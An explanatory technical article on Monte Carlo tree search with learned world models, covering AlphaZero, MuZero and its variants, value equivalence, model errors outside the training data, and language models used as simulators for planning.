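# Monte Carlo tree search with learned world models, and its failures outside the training data

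## Tree search, learned models and the limits of training data

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses an action by looking at possible futures. A program grows a tree whose root is the present situation and whose branches are sequences of actions, and it spends most of its effort on the branches that look good so far. The computer scientist Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006. In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined MCTS with neural networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The method has since spread well beyond board games. *Beyond Games* (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023) reviewed 129 articles that apply MCTS combined with neural networks to other problems.

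To look ahead, the program needs to predict where each action leads. In chess or Go, the rules determine this exactly. Nobody can write down complete rules for a robot arm in a kitchen, so researchers train a model on recorded experience and search using its predictions. The model can be wrong, especially about situations missing from its training data.

### A game with five counters

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The state is everything that matters for what happens next, which here is the number of counters left and whose turn it is. An action is a choice open to the player, such as taking one counter. The reward is the score the player tries to collect, such as 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Taking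 two whenever possible is one policy, and tossing a coin to decide is another.

The value of a state is the total reward that a player can expect from there on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it relative to a policy, because it depends on how the players choose their moves. With five counters, if both players toss coins, the player who moves first wins with probability 0.5625, so the state is worth 0.5625. If both play perfectly, it is worth 1, because the first player always wins by taking two. That leaves three, the opponent has to leave one or two, and the first player takes the rest.

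A program could list all eight possible courses of play in this game, but Go has far too many to list, so a program must choose which ones to examine.

### The four phases

MCTS repeats four phases: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. One pass through all four is a simulation, which runs inside the program without making a move in the actual game.

Selection starts at the root and follows actions down the existing tree, using a formula that balances promising actions against rarely tried ones. It stops at a leaf, a node with no children yet. Expansion adds one or more new nodes there. Evaluation estimates how good the new position is. In the classic version, the program plays the game out, often with random moves, and records who won. AlphaZero, the general board-game program that followed AlphaGo, instead uses a neural network that takes in the position and outputs a value estimate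 and a policy prior. These are learned guesses at how well the game will go and which actions are worth trying. Backup carries the result up the path to the root, adding one visit to each action and updating its average result. In a two-player game, the result is scored for alternating players at each level, since one player's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the program evaluates positions in the counter game by random play. Taking two counters at the start leaves the opponent with three, and the first player wins three random games in four. Taking one leaves the opponent with four, and the first player wins only three in eight. Taking two is the right move and already has the higher average, so selection sends more simulations down that branch. Deeper in the branch, the search finds the winning replies, and the average rises towards 1.

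When the program has used up its budget of simulations, it usually plays the action with the most visits or picks one with probability proportional to its visits. It searches again for its next real move. Budgets vary considerably; in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) used 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

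### The selection rule

Their program is MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which searches inside a learned model. Both programs select actions by essentially the same rule. In state *s*, choose the action *a* with the largest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of the simulations that took action *a* from *s*. P(s, a) is the policy prior, the probability that the network assigned to *a* before any search. N(s, a) is the number of visits to *a*, and N(s) is the total for all actions from *s*. The second term is an exploration bonus, and the constant *c* sets its weight relative to the first. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries *a* and grows slowly while the search tries other actions from *s*.

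Suppose *c* is 1.25 and the search has made ten visits. Action A averages 0.5 over six visits, and action B averages 0.4 over four.

| Priors (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3.16 / 7 ≈ 0.95 | 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3.16 / 5 ≈ 0.56 | A |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 3.16 / 7 ≈ 0.78 | 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 3.16 / 5 ≈ 0.80 | B |

The two rows have the same search results and differ only in the prior, which is the network's first guess. If the averages stayed where they are, the lopsided prior would send the next 24 simulations to A before B got another one.

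The prior's influence fades as the search continues. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) proves that the rule steers the visit counts towards the solution of a particular optimisation problem, which rewards a high average result and penalises straying from the prior. The weight on the penalty is c·√N / (N + number of actions), where N is the number of visits. With two actions and *c* at 1.25, the weight is about 0.33 after ten visits and 0.04 after 800. A long search therefore relies much more on its own averages than on the prior, and whether that is an improvement depends on where the averages come from.

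In MuZero's version, *c* rises slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 to about 1.29 at 800 visits. Because scores in Atari games have no natural upper limit, MuZero also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far.

### Kinds of world model

The four phases do not depend on how the program gets from a state and an action to the next state. The part of the program that does this is the world model. The term has no settled meaning, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) acknowledges at the outset. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrow sense, a learned function for the next state paired with a learned function for the reward, and a broad sense that includes nearly any general-purpose simulator. For tree search, the useful definition is anything that predicts what follows from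 a state and an action, whether a machine learned it or a person wrote it.

The oldest kind of model used in tree search is a set of written rules. AlphaZero uses a program that implements the rules of chess, so its search tree contains only positions that legal moves can produce, though its network can misjudge them.

Other models predict observations, in practice mostly images or video, so a person can look at the output and see whether it makes sense. But generating it takes a lot of compute, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists physical inconsistency and drift over long horizons among the weaknesses. For example, every frame of a video can look right even though the model has lost track of an object that went behind a cupboard.

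MuZero belongs to a third family, whose models predict a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the situation inside the network, and use it to predict the reward, the value and the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a model "value-equivalent" because it is trained to predict the quantities that matter for planning and not to reconstruct the observation, which a planner rarely needs. This reduces the computation needed for search. However, nobody can check a hidden state against the world, because Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require it to match any real state.

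Language models can also serve as the world model. In most of the work that *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys, the state is the reasoning written so far and an action is the next step. The transition is then trivial, because adding a sentence to a text gives exactly one longer text. Some systems also use the language model to simulate something outside the text. RAP, one of the methods in the survey, uses the model to predict both the next state and the reward.

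Finally, the model can be a program that a learning system produces from data. Such a program is fast and readable, like written rules, but it may be wrong, like a learned model. *CASSANDRA* (2026) describes MCTS on world models of this type, with a new search after each real action. In its comparison of predictions, the two versions of CASSANDRA took 8.4 and 9.6 seconds, while the competing systems OfflineWorldCoder and WALL-E took 3.4 and 222 seconds. WALL-E's slowness and cost also hindered the planning tests.

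### What the data covers

A learned model's training distribution is the spread of situations and actions from which its training examples come. Machine-learning researchers call an input that differs markedly from it "out of distribution", but they don't agree on how different it must be. Some people reserve the phrase for entirely new classes of thing, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes, while others include a change of style or setting.

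Coverage is a finer notion and more useful for planning. It is how well the data represents a given combination of state and action. The combination matters because a state can appear thousands of times in the data even if one of its available actions was never taken there.

Suppose a model learns the counters game from records in which an expert always moved first and the opponents tried every legal move. The expert always takes two from five, the opponent takes one or two from the remaining three, and the expert clears what is left. The game allows nine combinations of pile and action, but these records contain only five. The missing four include taking one from five and both moves from a pile of four. A network that had learned subtraction would get these four right, but one that had only fitted the five examples might not. Both would score perfectly on the records, even if they included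 another million games by the same expert.

*Two Actions from One State* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. Training rewards a model for predicting what happened after the recorded action, but planning uses the model to compare that action with others that nobody took. If the state largely determines the recorded action, the data may not show what a different action would have done. More recordings may not help unless they include different actions from the same state. *OpenWAM* (2026) makes the same observation about robots that learn from successful demonstrations, which show only the outcomes of actions that the demonstrator chose.

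Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, measured how large the gap can be. The task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target in a simulator. One model learned from human demonstrations alone. The other also trained on about 48,000 transitions produced by randomly disturbing the demonstrated actions. The two models predicted the results of recorded actions in unseen demonstrations equally well. Under random actions, the typical error in the block's predicted position ten steps ahead was 14.8 pixels for the first model and 7.1 for the second. On average, the first model did slightly worse than a forecast that assumed no action.

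A test on held-out demonstrations would have missed this, but it showed up in planning. Pandya scored each attempt by how much of the target the block came to cover. With the model trained only on demonstrations, the better of two planning methods reached 43.8 percent, while the same network's policy reached 72.1 percent without planning. With the broader data, planning reached 78.4 percent. This was one small simulated task, and the planner compared 256 candidate action sequences at a time rather than growing a tree. The added data contained both new states and new actions, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

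The variety of training data can matter even when the amount stays fixed. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compares two training sets for each of two tasks. Both sets contained the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 attempts by a robot policy, including failures. In one set, the attempts came from an early version of the policy whose behavior was still varied, and in the other, they came from the final, narrower version. The model trained on the more varied attempts predicted held-out data better at every horizon tested.

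### Why there is always an answer

A trained network returns an ordinary output, not an error, even when an input is far from its training data. The network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, which can be computed for any list of numbers of the right length.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on the function x², with x between −3 and 3, and then tested them on values up to 6 in either direction. All the networks fitted the training range almost exactly. A ReLU network, a common type, builds its curve out of straight pieces, and the last piece continues in a straight line past the last data point. Its slope is about 6, so the network computes roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network made of sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20. One made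 of GELU units, a type common in language models, stayed closest to x² within the tested range, but at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

Errors like these are not inevitable, so *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory book, overstates the problem when it says that a model given an input it was not trained on "will answer incorrectly". A ReLU network that learns the absolute value of x stays correct however far out the input lies, because the true function is also made of straight pieces and the data shows the corner where they meet. Rocha and colleagues also discuss a different pattern, which Kang and colleagues found in networks with many inputs. As the input gets stranger, the output drifts towards a constant that is roughly the best single guess for the training data as a whole. Rocha and colleagues consider this more dangerous in some respects, because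 a middling number arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

When an input lies outside the training data, the model's output may be right, wildly wrong, or wrong but plausible, and its format is the same in each case. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* makes clear that recognising such inputs is a separate problem from handling them well, and a model that can do one may be bad at the other.

Plain MCTS does neither. Its selection rule uses an average, a prior and visit counts, but not the amount of data behind a prediction, so it treats a node based on ten thousand examples the same way as a node based on none. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method often relies on the assumption that the simulator and the real world are identical. This assumption holds for chess and Go but fails for learned models,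 so some designers limit the search. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), for example, keeps the tree shallow so that prediction errors have few steps over which to build up. But even a shallow tree tries actions that nobody has taken yet, and some of those will lie outside the training data.

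## From AlphaZero to MuZero: search with given and learned rules

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and a typical one allows roughly 250 moves. Programs that ran MCTS with random playouts got no further than amateur level. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo passed that level by adding neural networks, which DeepMind trained on 30 million positions from expert human games and then on games the program played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. All three programs had the exact rules of their games, whereas MuZero, which followed in 2019, searches without them.

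### AlphaZero: a learned judge inside exact rules

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the outputs of AlphaZero's network as a prior *p(a)* for each move *a* and a value estimate *v*, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights. The program plays against itself, searching before every move, and each finished game yields training examples. For every position in the game, the program records the final result *z* and the search probabilities *π(a)*, which reflect how often the search visited each move. Training then adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce the loss

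(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the prior towards the search probabilities, and the last keeps the weights small. If the network gave a move a prior of 0.3 but the search spent 600 of its 800 simulations on it, the target for that move becomes 0.75. The search usually selects better moves than the network alone, so training the network to match the search improves it, and the next search starts from a better prior.

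After 700,000 training steps, AlphaZero played 100-game matches against the strongest programs available. It beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected that the fixed minute per move and a small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish. In a later match of 1,000 games, under conditions closer to those of a computer chess championship, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

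Silver and colleagues used the same design for every game but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game in three ways, which Schrittwieser and colleagues list in an appendix to the MuZero paper. A simulator computes the position after each move, supplies the legal moves at every node, and stops the search where the game has ended. MuZero's search uses the rules only for the list of legal moves at the root.

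### Three learned functions

MuZero keeps AlphaZero's style of search and puts learned functions where the simulator used to be.

- The representation function *h* turns recent observations into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value estimate: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

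The subscript *t* counts real moves and the superscript *k* counts imagined ones, so s³ is the hidden state three imagined actions after the present. In Atari games, *h* compresses the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, about 1.18 million numbers in total, into 9,216 numbers.

Suppose that MuZero is playing an Atari game and has already run a few simulations. The root holds s⁰, which *h* computed from the real screens. The next simulation goes as follows:

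1. **Selection.** The selection rule picks "left" at the root. An earlier simulation tried this, so the tree already holds the resulting state s¹ and a predicted reward of 1. From s¹ the rule picks "fire", which no simulation has tried there.
2. **Expansion.** The program gives s¹ and "fire" to *g*, which returns a reward of 0 and a new hidden state s².
3. **Evaluation.** The program gives s² to *f*, which returns a prior over the next actions and a value estimate of 10.
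4. **Backup.** MuZero discounts future rewards in Atari by a factor of 0.997 per step, so this path is worth 1 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 10 ≈ 10.94. If "left" had averaged 9 over three visits, it now averages about 9.5 over four.

Each simulation calls *g* and *f* at most once, so a search takes about as much computation as one of AlphaZero's. *h* runs only at the root, on real observations. Every state below the root comes from *g*, so reaching a node six actions deep means applying *g* six times, each time to the previous state.

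### Training over five steps

To train the three functions together, the program picks a moment *t* from a stored game and encodes the observations up to that point with *h*. It then unrolls *g* for K steps, using the actions that it actually took in that game. At each step it compares the predictions with what happened. The loss is

lₜ(θ) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

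Here *u* is the reward the environment gave, *π* is the search policy at that later moment, and *z* is the value target. In board games, *z* is the final result. In Atari, where a game can last half an hour, *z* is the sum of the next ten real rewards and the search's value estimate for the position reached after them. The functions lʳ, lᵛ and lᵖ measure the error in reward, value and policy. Board games have no rewards before the end, so the program omits the reward term for them.

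None of these terms compares s³ with the real position three moves later, or even with *h*'s encoding of that position. The hidden state can be anything from which *f* and *g* can compute the right rewards, values and policies.

Schrittwieser and colleagues set K to 5 in all their experiments, but the search can go deeper than five steps, and their recorded search depths show that it did. Training checks only the first five predictions along the actions the program took, while the search also relies on deeper predictions and on predictions for other actions.

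### Results on board games and Atari

For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on a million batches of 2,048 positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, a strong result because AlphaZero had a perfect simulator. MuZero also used a smaller network, with 16 blocks of layers per evaluation against AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues speculate that the hidden states may store earlier computation, so that each application of *g* adds to an analysis already under way.

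The Atari test covered 57 games. Researchers report a human-normalised score, where random play gets 0 percent and a human tester gets 100 percent. The table compares MuZero with two programs that learn without a model of the environment, R2D2 and LASER.

| Program | Frames of experience | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% |
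| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not reported |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731.1% | 2,168.9% |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 Atari games, but its results varied widely. Its human-normalized score was more than 28,000 percent in Time Pilot, while in six games it did worse than the human tester. It got no points in Montezuma's Revenge, a game famous for its rare rewards. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go.

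To learn more from the same experience, the Reanalyze variant searches positions from stored games again with the newest network and uses the resulting policies as targets in 80 percent of its training updates. This improves the targets but adds no new states or actions to the data.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise definition of value equivalence, the idea that a model for planning only has to get values and rewards right. Take any policy *π* and a function *v* that assigns a number to every state. One step of look-ahead from state *s* gives

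T_π v(s) = expected value of [ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where *A* is the action that the policy picks, *S′* is the state that follows and *γ* is the discount. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every state, every policy in the first set and every function in the second.

A model can pass this test while predicting the wrong state. Suppose a robot goes through a door into a red room, but its model predicts a blue one. If both rooms are worth 5 and the predicted reward matches the real one, the look-ahead gives the same value, so the error is harmless for that task. If the red room is worth 1 and the blue room 3 in a new task, the same prediction makes the robot overestimate the value of going through the door.

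Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions to the sets can only shrink the class of equivalent models. With enough of both, only the true model remains. They also bound how fast the class shrinks. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. Under their bound, two independent policies and five independent functions could leave as many as 100 of those free, and fixing all 180 takes ten functions.

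Grimm and colleagues defend this kind of training by arguing that a network of limited size should not use its capacity on irrelevant detail. They prove that when the available models are too simple to be perfect, the one that best fits the observed transitions may fail the equivalence test even though another passes it. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), makes the same argument against conventional models, which may represent parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

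"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" counts MuZero among the successes that the principle explains. But MuZero only approximates value equivalence, and it does so on the games it has recorded. Value equivalence is also defined for a particular set of policies, but a search is meant to find a policy better than the ones tried so far. A model that is value equivalent for the old policies may not be for the new one.

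### Illegal moves and finished games

At each real turn, MuZero receives the legal moves from the environment and removes all others from the root of the tree. It doesn't have this information deeper in the tree, so it removes no moves there. In the counters game, for instance, the search could take two counters from a pile of one, and *g* would still return a hidden state and a reward.

Schrittwieser and colleagues say that this works because the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. Only the prior keeps the search from trying illegal moves. If an illegal move has a prior of 0.0001, its exploration bonus after 800 visits to the node is about 1.29 × 0.0001 × √800 ≈ 0.004, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. An untried move starts with an average value of 0, so the search would try the illegal one only if every legal move scored below 0.004,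 which will be rare when the prior is this small. In a position unlike any in the training games, however, the prior is also a guess and may not be this small.

MuZero handles the end of the game similarly. AlphaZero's search stops at a final position and uses the true result, whereas MuZero's can continue past it, for example by taking more counters from an empty pile. To make this harmless, training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same value however many moves follow. MuZero's strength in board games suggests that both methods work well in practice, but neither rules out illegal continuations the way AlphaZero's simulator does.

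### EfficientZero: comparing predictions with observations

MuZero needed a great deal of experience to achieve its results. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows about two hours of play in each. Their implementation of MuZero averaged 56.2 percent of the human score. They attributed the low score to the training signal. A reward is one number and often zero, the value targets are noisy, and the policy targets come from a search that depends on the model. Together these give *g* very little information about what happens next.

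EfficientZero adds a consistency loss. At each of five unrolled steps, *g* predicts the next hidden state and *h* encodes the real next observation. Training moves the prediction towards that encoding but holds the encoding fixed, which helps to stop the network from minimizing the loss by mapping everything to the same state.

EfficientZero makes two other changes. One concerns the timing of rewards. In the game of Pong it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to say in exactly which frame, so the network predicts the total reward over several steps and not each reward separately. The other deals with old data, whose value targets reflect an older and weaker policy. For these, the program uses fewer of the recorded rewards and runs a new search from the point where it stops. Ye and colleagues removed each component in turn:

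| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without summed rewards | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without correction for old data | about 147% | 83.6% |
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |

The consistency loss matters most. To find out why, Ye and colleagues trained a decoder, a network that reconstructs the screen from a hidden state. It worked on the states that *h* computed from real screens, with or without the consistency loss. On the states that *g* predicted, it could reconstruct the basic scene only if training had included the loss. This is direct evidence that when a model is trained only on rewards, values and policies, its predicted states can drift within five steps from the states it computes from real screens. It does not prove that the predicted states had lost the information, since they might have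 held it in a form that the decoder could not use.

In a small replication for a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, Popovici (2025) added only the consistency loss to MuZero Reanalyze. The loss raised the average score in Pong and Breakout but lowered it in Ms. Pac-Man. A loss that made the network reconstruct the screen pixel by pixel did not help in any of the three games. These results are tentative because each version had only five to ten runs, with large differences between them. But Popovici's plain MuZero scored 7.4 in Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21, while Ye and colleagues reported −6.7 for theirs. Some of EfficientZero's advantage over MuZero may therefore reflect details of implementation.

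Even the consistency loss uses a learned target, the output of *h*, which the program can compute only for actions it took. The loss ties the model more closely to the recorded data but provides no target for untried actions.

### Stochastic MuZero: room for chance

MuZero's *g* returns a single next state, which suits chess but not games with dice. Suppose a player sees how a coin landed, then bets on heads or tails and wins 10 for a correct bet. The player can win 10 every time. A model trained on bets placed at random would value either bet at 5 if it had only one state for "the coin has landed", because that state merges heads and tails into a situation that never occurs.

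*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) presents Stochastic MuZero, which splits each transition into two steps. The action first leads to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the next roll. A chance outcome then leads to the next state. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the usual selection rule picks an action, and chance nodes, where the program draws an outcome from probabilities the model learned.

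The program receives no list of possible outcomes. During training, an encoder network sorts what happened into a fixed set of codes, and the model learns how likely each code is. It came to use 21 codes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one in Go. The model thus learned a feature of the rules that no one had supplied, at least in games where self-play produces every kind of roll many times.

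Stochastic MuZero matched MuZero in Go and did much better in 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. It also outperformed GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong conventional backgammon program that searches several million positions per move, while using a much smaller search.

### Gumbel MuZero and the choice of actions

In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) kept the model and changed the search. They were concerned that a short search can make play worse. Suppose three actions have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last one wins, with a value of 1 against 0 for the others. Sampling an action from the prior scores 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most likely actions finds a value of 0 for both, picks one of them and scores 0.

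Gumbel MuZero draws the actions to try at random, favoring likelier ones and never drawing the same action twice. It is named after the Gumbel distribution, which supplies the random numbers for the draw. In the example, the two drawn actions include the winning one about 49 percent of the time, so the average rises to as much as 0.49. With a larger budget, the search eliminates actions at the root in rounds. For example, it divides 200 simulations into four rounds, starting with 16 actions and dropping the worse half of those remaining after each round.

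In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Danihelka and colleagues also prove that their basic method does at least as well as the prior on average, assuming that the search correctly evaluates the actions it tries. That assumption may be close to true with exact rules and a good value network. But in MuZero the evaluations come from *g* and *f*, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in them.

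Other variants handle actions too numerous to list, such as the possible angles of a robot's joint. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) introduces Sampled MuZero, which plans over a small random sample of actions. Yang, Wei and Duvaud (2020), in *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model*, let the sample grow during the search. A node with *n* visits is allowed about C·nᵅ actions, where *α* lies between 0 and 1. If C is 1 and α is 0.5, four visits allow two actions and 100 visits allow ten. A longer search therefore tries more actions at each node as well as longer sequences.

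### Changes since 2024

MuZero is now textbook material. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses it to illustrate world models built for planning, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a chapter on it and its variants. Much of the recent research replaces the network used for *g*.

In MuZero, *g* receives only the latest hidden state and the next action, so it cannot recover information that the state has lost. *UniZero* (2024) instead uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can also use earlier steps. UniZero clearly outperformed the alternatives on a benchmark that requires long memory. A single UniZero model also learned all the Atari 100k games about as well as separately trained models did. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) presents ScaleZero, which extends UniZero's shared model to simulated robot control and text adventures.

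*TransZero* (2025) also uses a transformer, but to speed up the search. MuZero adds one node per simulation because each application of *g* needs the previous result, whereas TransZero can expand many nodes in parallel.

In *OptionZero* (2025), the network learns "options", sequences of several actions that the search can treat as a single branch of the tree. The search can then look further ahead with the same number of simulations. Predicting three actions ahead may take one application of *g* where MuZero needs three, so errors have fewer steps in which to build up, provided that the model predicts the result of the whole sequence well.

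## Language models as simulators for tree search

MuZero needed billions of frames of experience to learn how Atari games work. A language model trained on ordinary text already contains much information about kitchens, web pages and arithmetic. Since 2023, researchers have tried to use such models in tree search without training a new one for each task. Their systems follow three designs, which differ in what produces the next state.

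| Design | What a node holds | What produces the next node | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted world | A description of a situation | The language model predicts it | The prediction may be false |
| Reasoning text | The question and the reasoning so far | A program appends the next step | The step may be false |
| Real actions | The actions so far and what followed | The environment carries out the action | The search may be unable to undo it |

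### RAP: predicting where the blocks are

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP (Reasoning via Planning). RAP uses the same language model with one prompt to propose or rate actions and another to predict the state that follows.

One of their tests was Blocksworld, an old planning puzzle in which a hand that holds one block at a time has to build certain stacks. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to have blue on yellow. The shortest plan is to unstack red, put it on the table, pick up blue and stack it on yellow. A simulation that finds this plan goes as follows:

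1. **Proposed action.** An ordinary program lists the legal moves, which are to unstack red or pick up yellow. The language model assigns each a probability, whose logarithm is the first part of the reward. A probability of 0.6 for unstacking red gives ln 0.6 ≈ −0.5.
2. **Predicted arrangement.** The language model receives the arrangement and the action and predicts what changes: the hand now holds red, and nothing sits on blue. The program updates its description to match.
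3. **Reward.** The second part of the reward grows with the number of goal conditions that the predicted arrangement meets, so here it stays at zero until blue is on yellow. The simulation keeps choosing moves and predicting their results until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. Meeting the whole goal earns a very large bonus.
4. **Backup.** RAP credits each action on the path with the rewards from that point on. If the four logarithms add up to −2 and the bonus is 100, unstacking red gets 98, and later simulations will favour it.

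When the search ends, RAP usually returns the path from its highest-scoring simulation.

Suppose that in step 2 the language model correctly predicts that nothing sits on blue but leaves out that the hand is full. The program checks legality against the predicted arrangement, so it offers "pick up blue" as a legal move. One more action puts blue on yellow, and the path earns the bonus after three actions. With real blocks, the hand would still be holding red and the second action would fail. If the prediction instead leaves out that nothing sits on blue, the program never offers "pick up blue", and the search cannot find the correct plan below that node however long it runs. In both cases the program applies the exact rules of Blocksworld to the wrong arrangement, and every later prediction starts from that arrangement.

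Hao and colleagues ran RAP with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, on 201 problems. The table compares RAP with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes a plan step by step without search.

| Method | 2 actions needed | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, LLaMA-33B | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 simulations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
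| RAP, 20 simulations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

With 20 simulations, RAP solved 64 percent of the problems overall and did better than GPT-4, even though it used a much weaker model. On a larger set, with Llama-2 70B, RAP solved 51 percent and chain of thought solved 5 percent, though RAP's rate fell to 9 percent on problems that need twelve actions. The language model's predictions don't account for all of the gain, because RAP also had a program that listed legal moves and another that compared the arrangement with the goal, while the chain-of-thought prompts contained only a few worked examples.

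### LLM-MCTS: guessing where things are

In *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023) use a language model to guess the starting state in LLM-MCTS and assume that the rules for how actions change the world are given. LLM-MCTS is nevertheless often listed alongside RAP as a system that uses a language model as its world model.

Suppose a household robot has to put an apple in the fridge but doesn't know where the apple is. The program queries the language model several times for places an apple might be. Each simulation draws one location for each object from the answers and applies the known rules from there. The language model also suggests actions, which serve as the policy prior. A simulation can start with objects in the wrong places, but each step follows the rules, and the program updates its guess if the robot opens a real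 cupboard and finds no apple.

On 800 simulated tasks, LLM-MCTS did better than the language model acting alone and much better than a search without the model's suggestions. Zhao and colleagues think the unguided search did poorly mainly because of the number of possibilities, not because of bad guesses about locations.

Multiplication illustrates when a language model plus a planning procedure should beat asking the model for the answer directly. GPT-4 multiplied single digits perfectly but got only 4 percent of four-digit products right. A program that applies long multiplication to GPT-4's single-digit products gets numbers of any length right. The rule of thumb is to use the language model for whichever part has the shorter description. A table of single-digit products is far smaller than a table of all four-digit products, which has about a hundred million entries.

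### A language model trained on board games

RAP's language model was given only a few examples of Blocksworld in its prompt. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) shows how much more accurate such a model can be after training on the right data. Its 2.7-billion-parameter model, built at Google DeepMind, has the architecture of a language model but was trained only on games written as text, so it cannot hold a conversation. Given a position and a move, it writes out the new position, the legal moves and an estimated chance of winning for each. MCTS can then run in chess without a chess program to supply the rules.

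The training data included 3.1 billion chess positions, with move values from Stockfish. The model updated the board correctly in 100.0 percent of cases, to one decimal place, on positions from chess puzzles, and in 99.6 percent on randomly generated boards that never arise in normal play. Memorisation does not explain this accuracy, because almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 of the test games had appeared in training.

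This is strong evidence that a network of this type can learn exact rules well enough for search, though it still makes errors that a program with the actual rules would not. At 99.6 percent accuracy, a search with 2,000 new boards would contain about eight wrong ones. Schultz and colleagues call their search robust to hallucinations because it gives a node a value of minus infinity when the program cannot parse the model's output. But the parser only catches bad formatting, so it would accept a correctly formatted board with a bishop on the wrong square.

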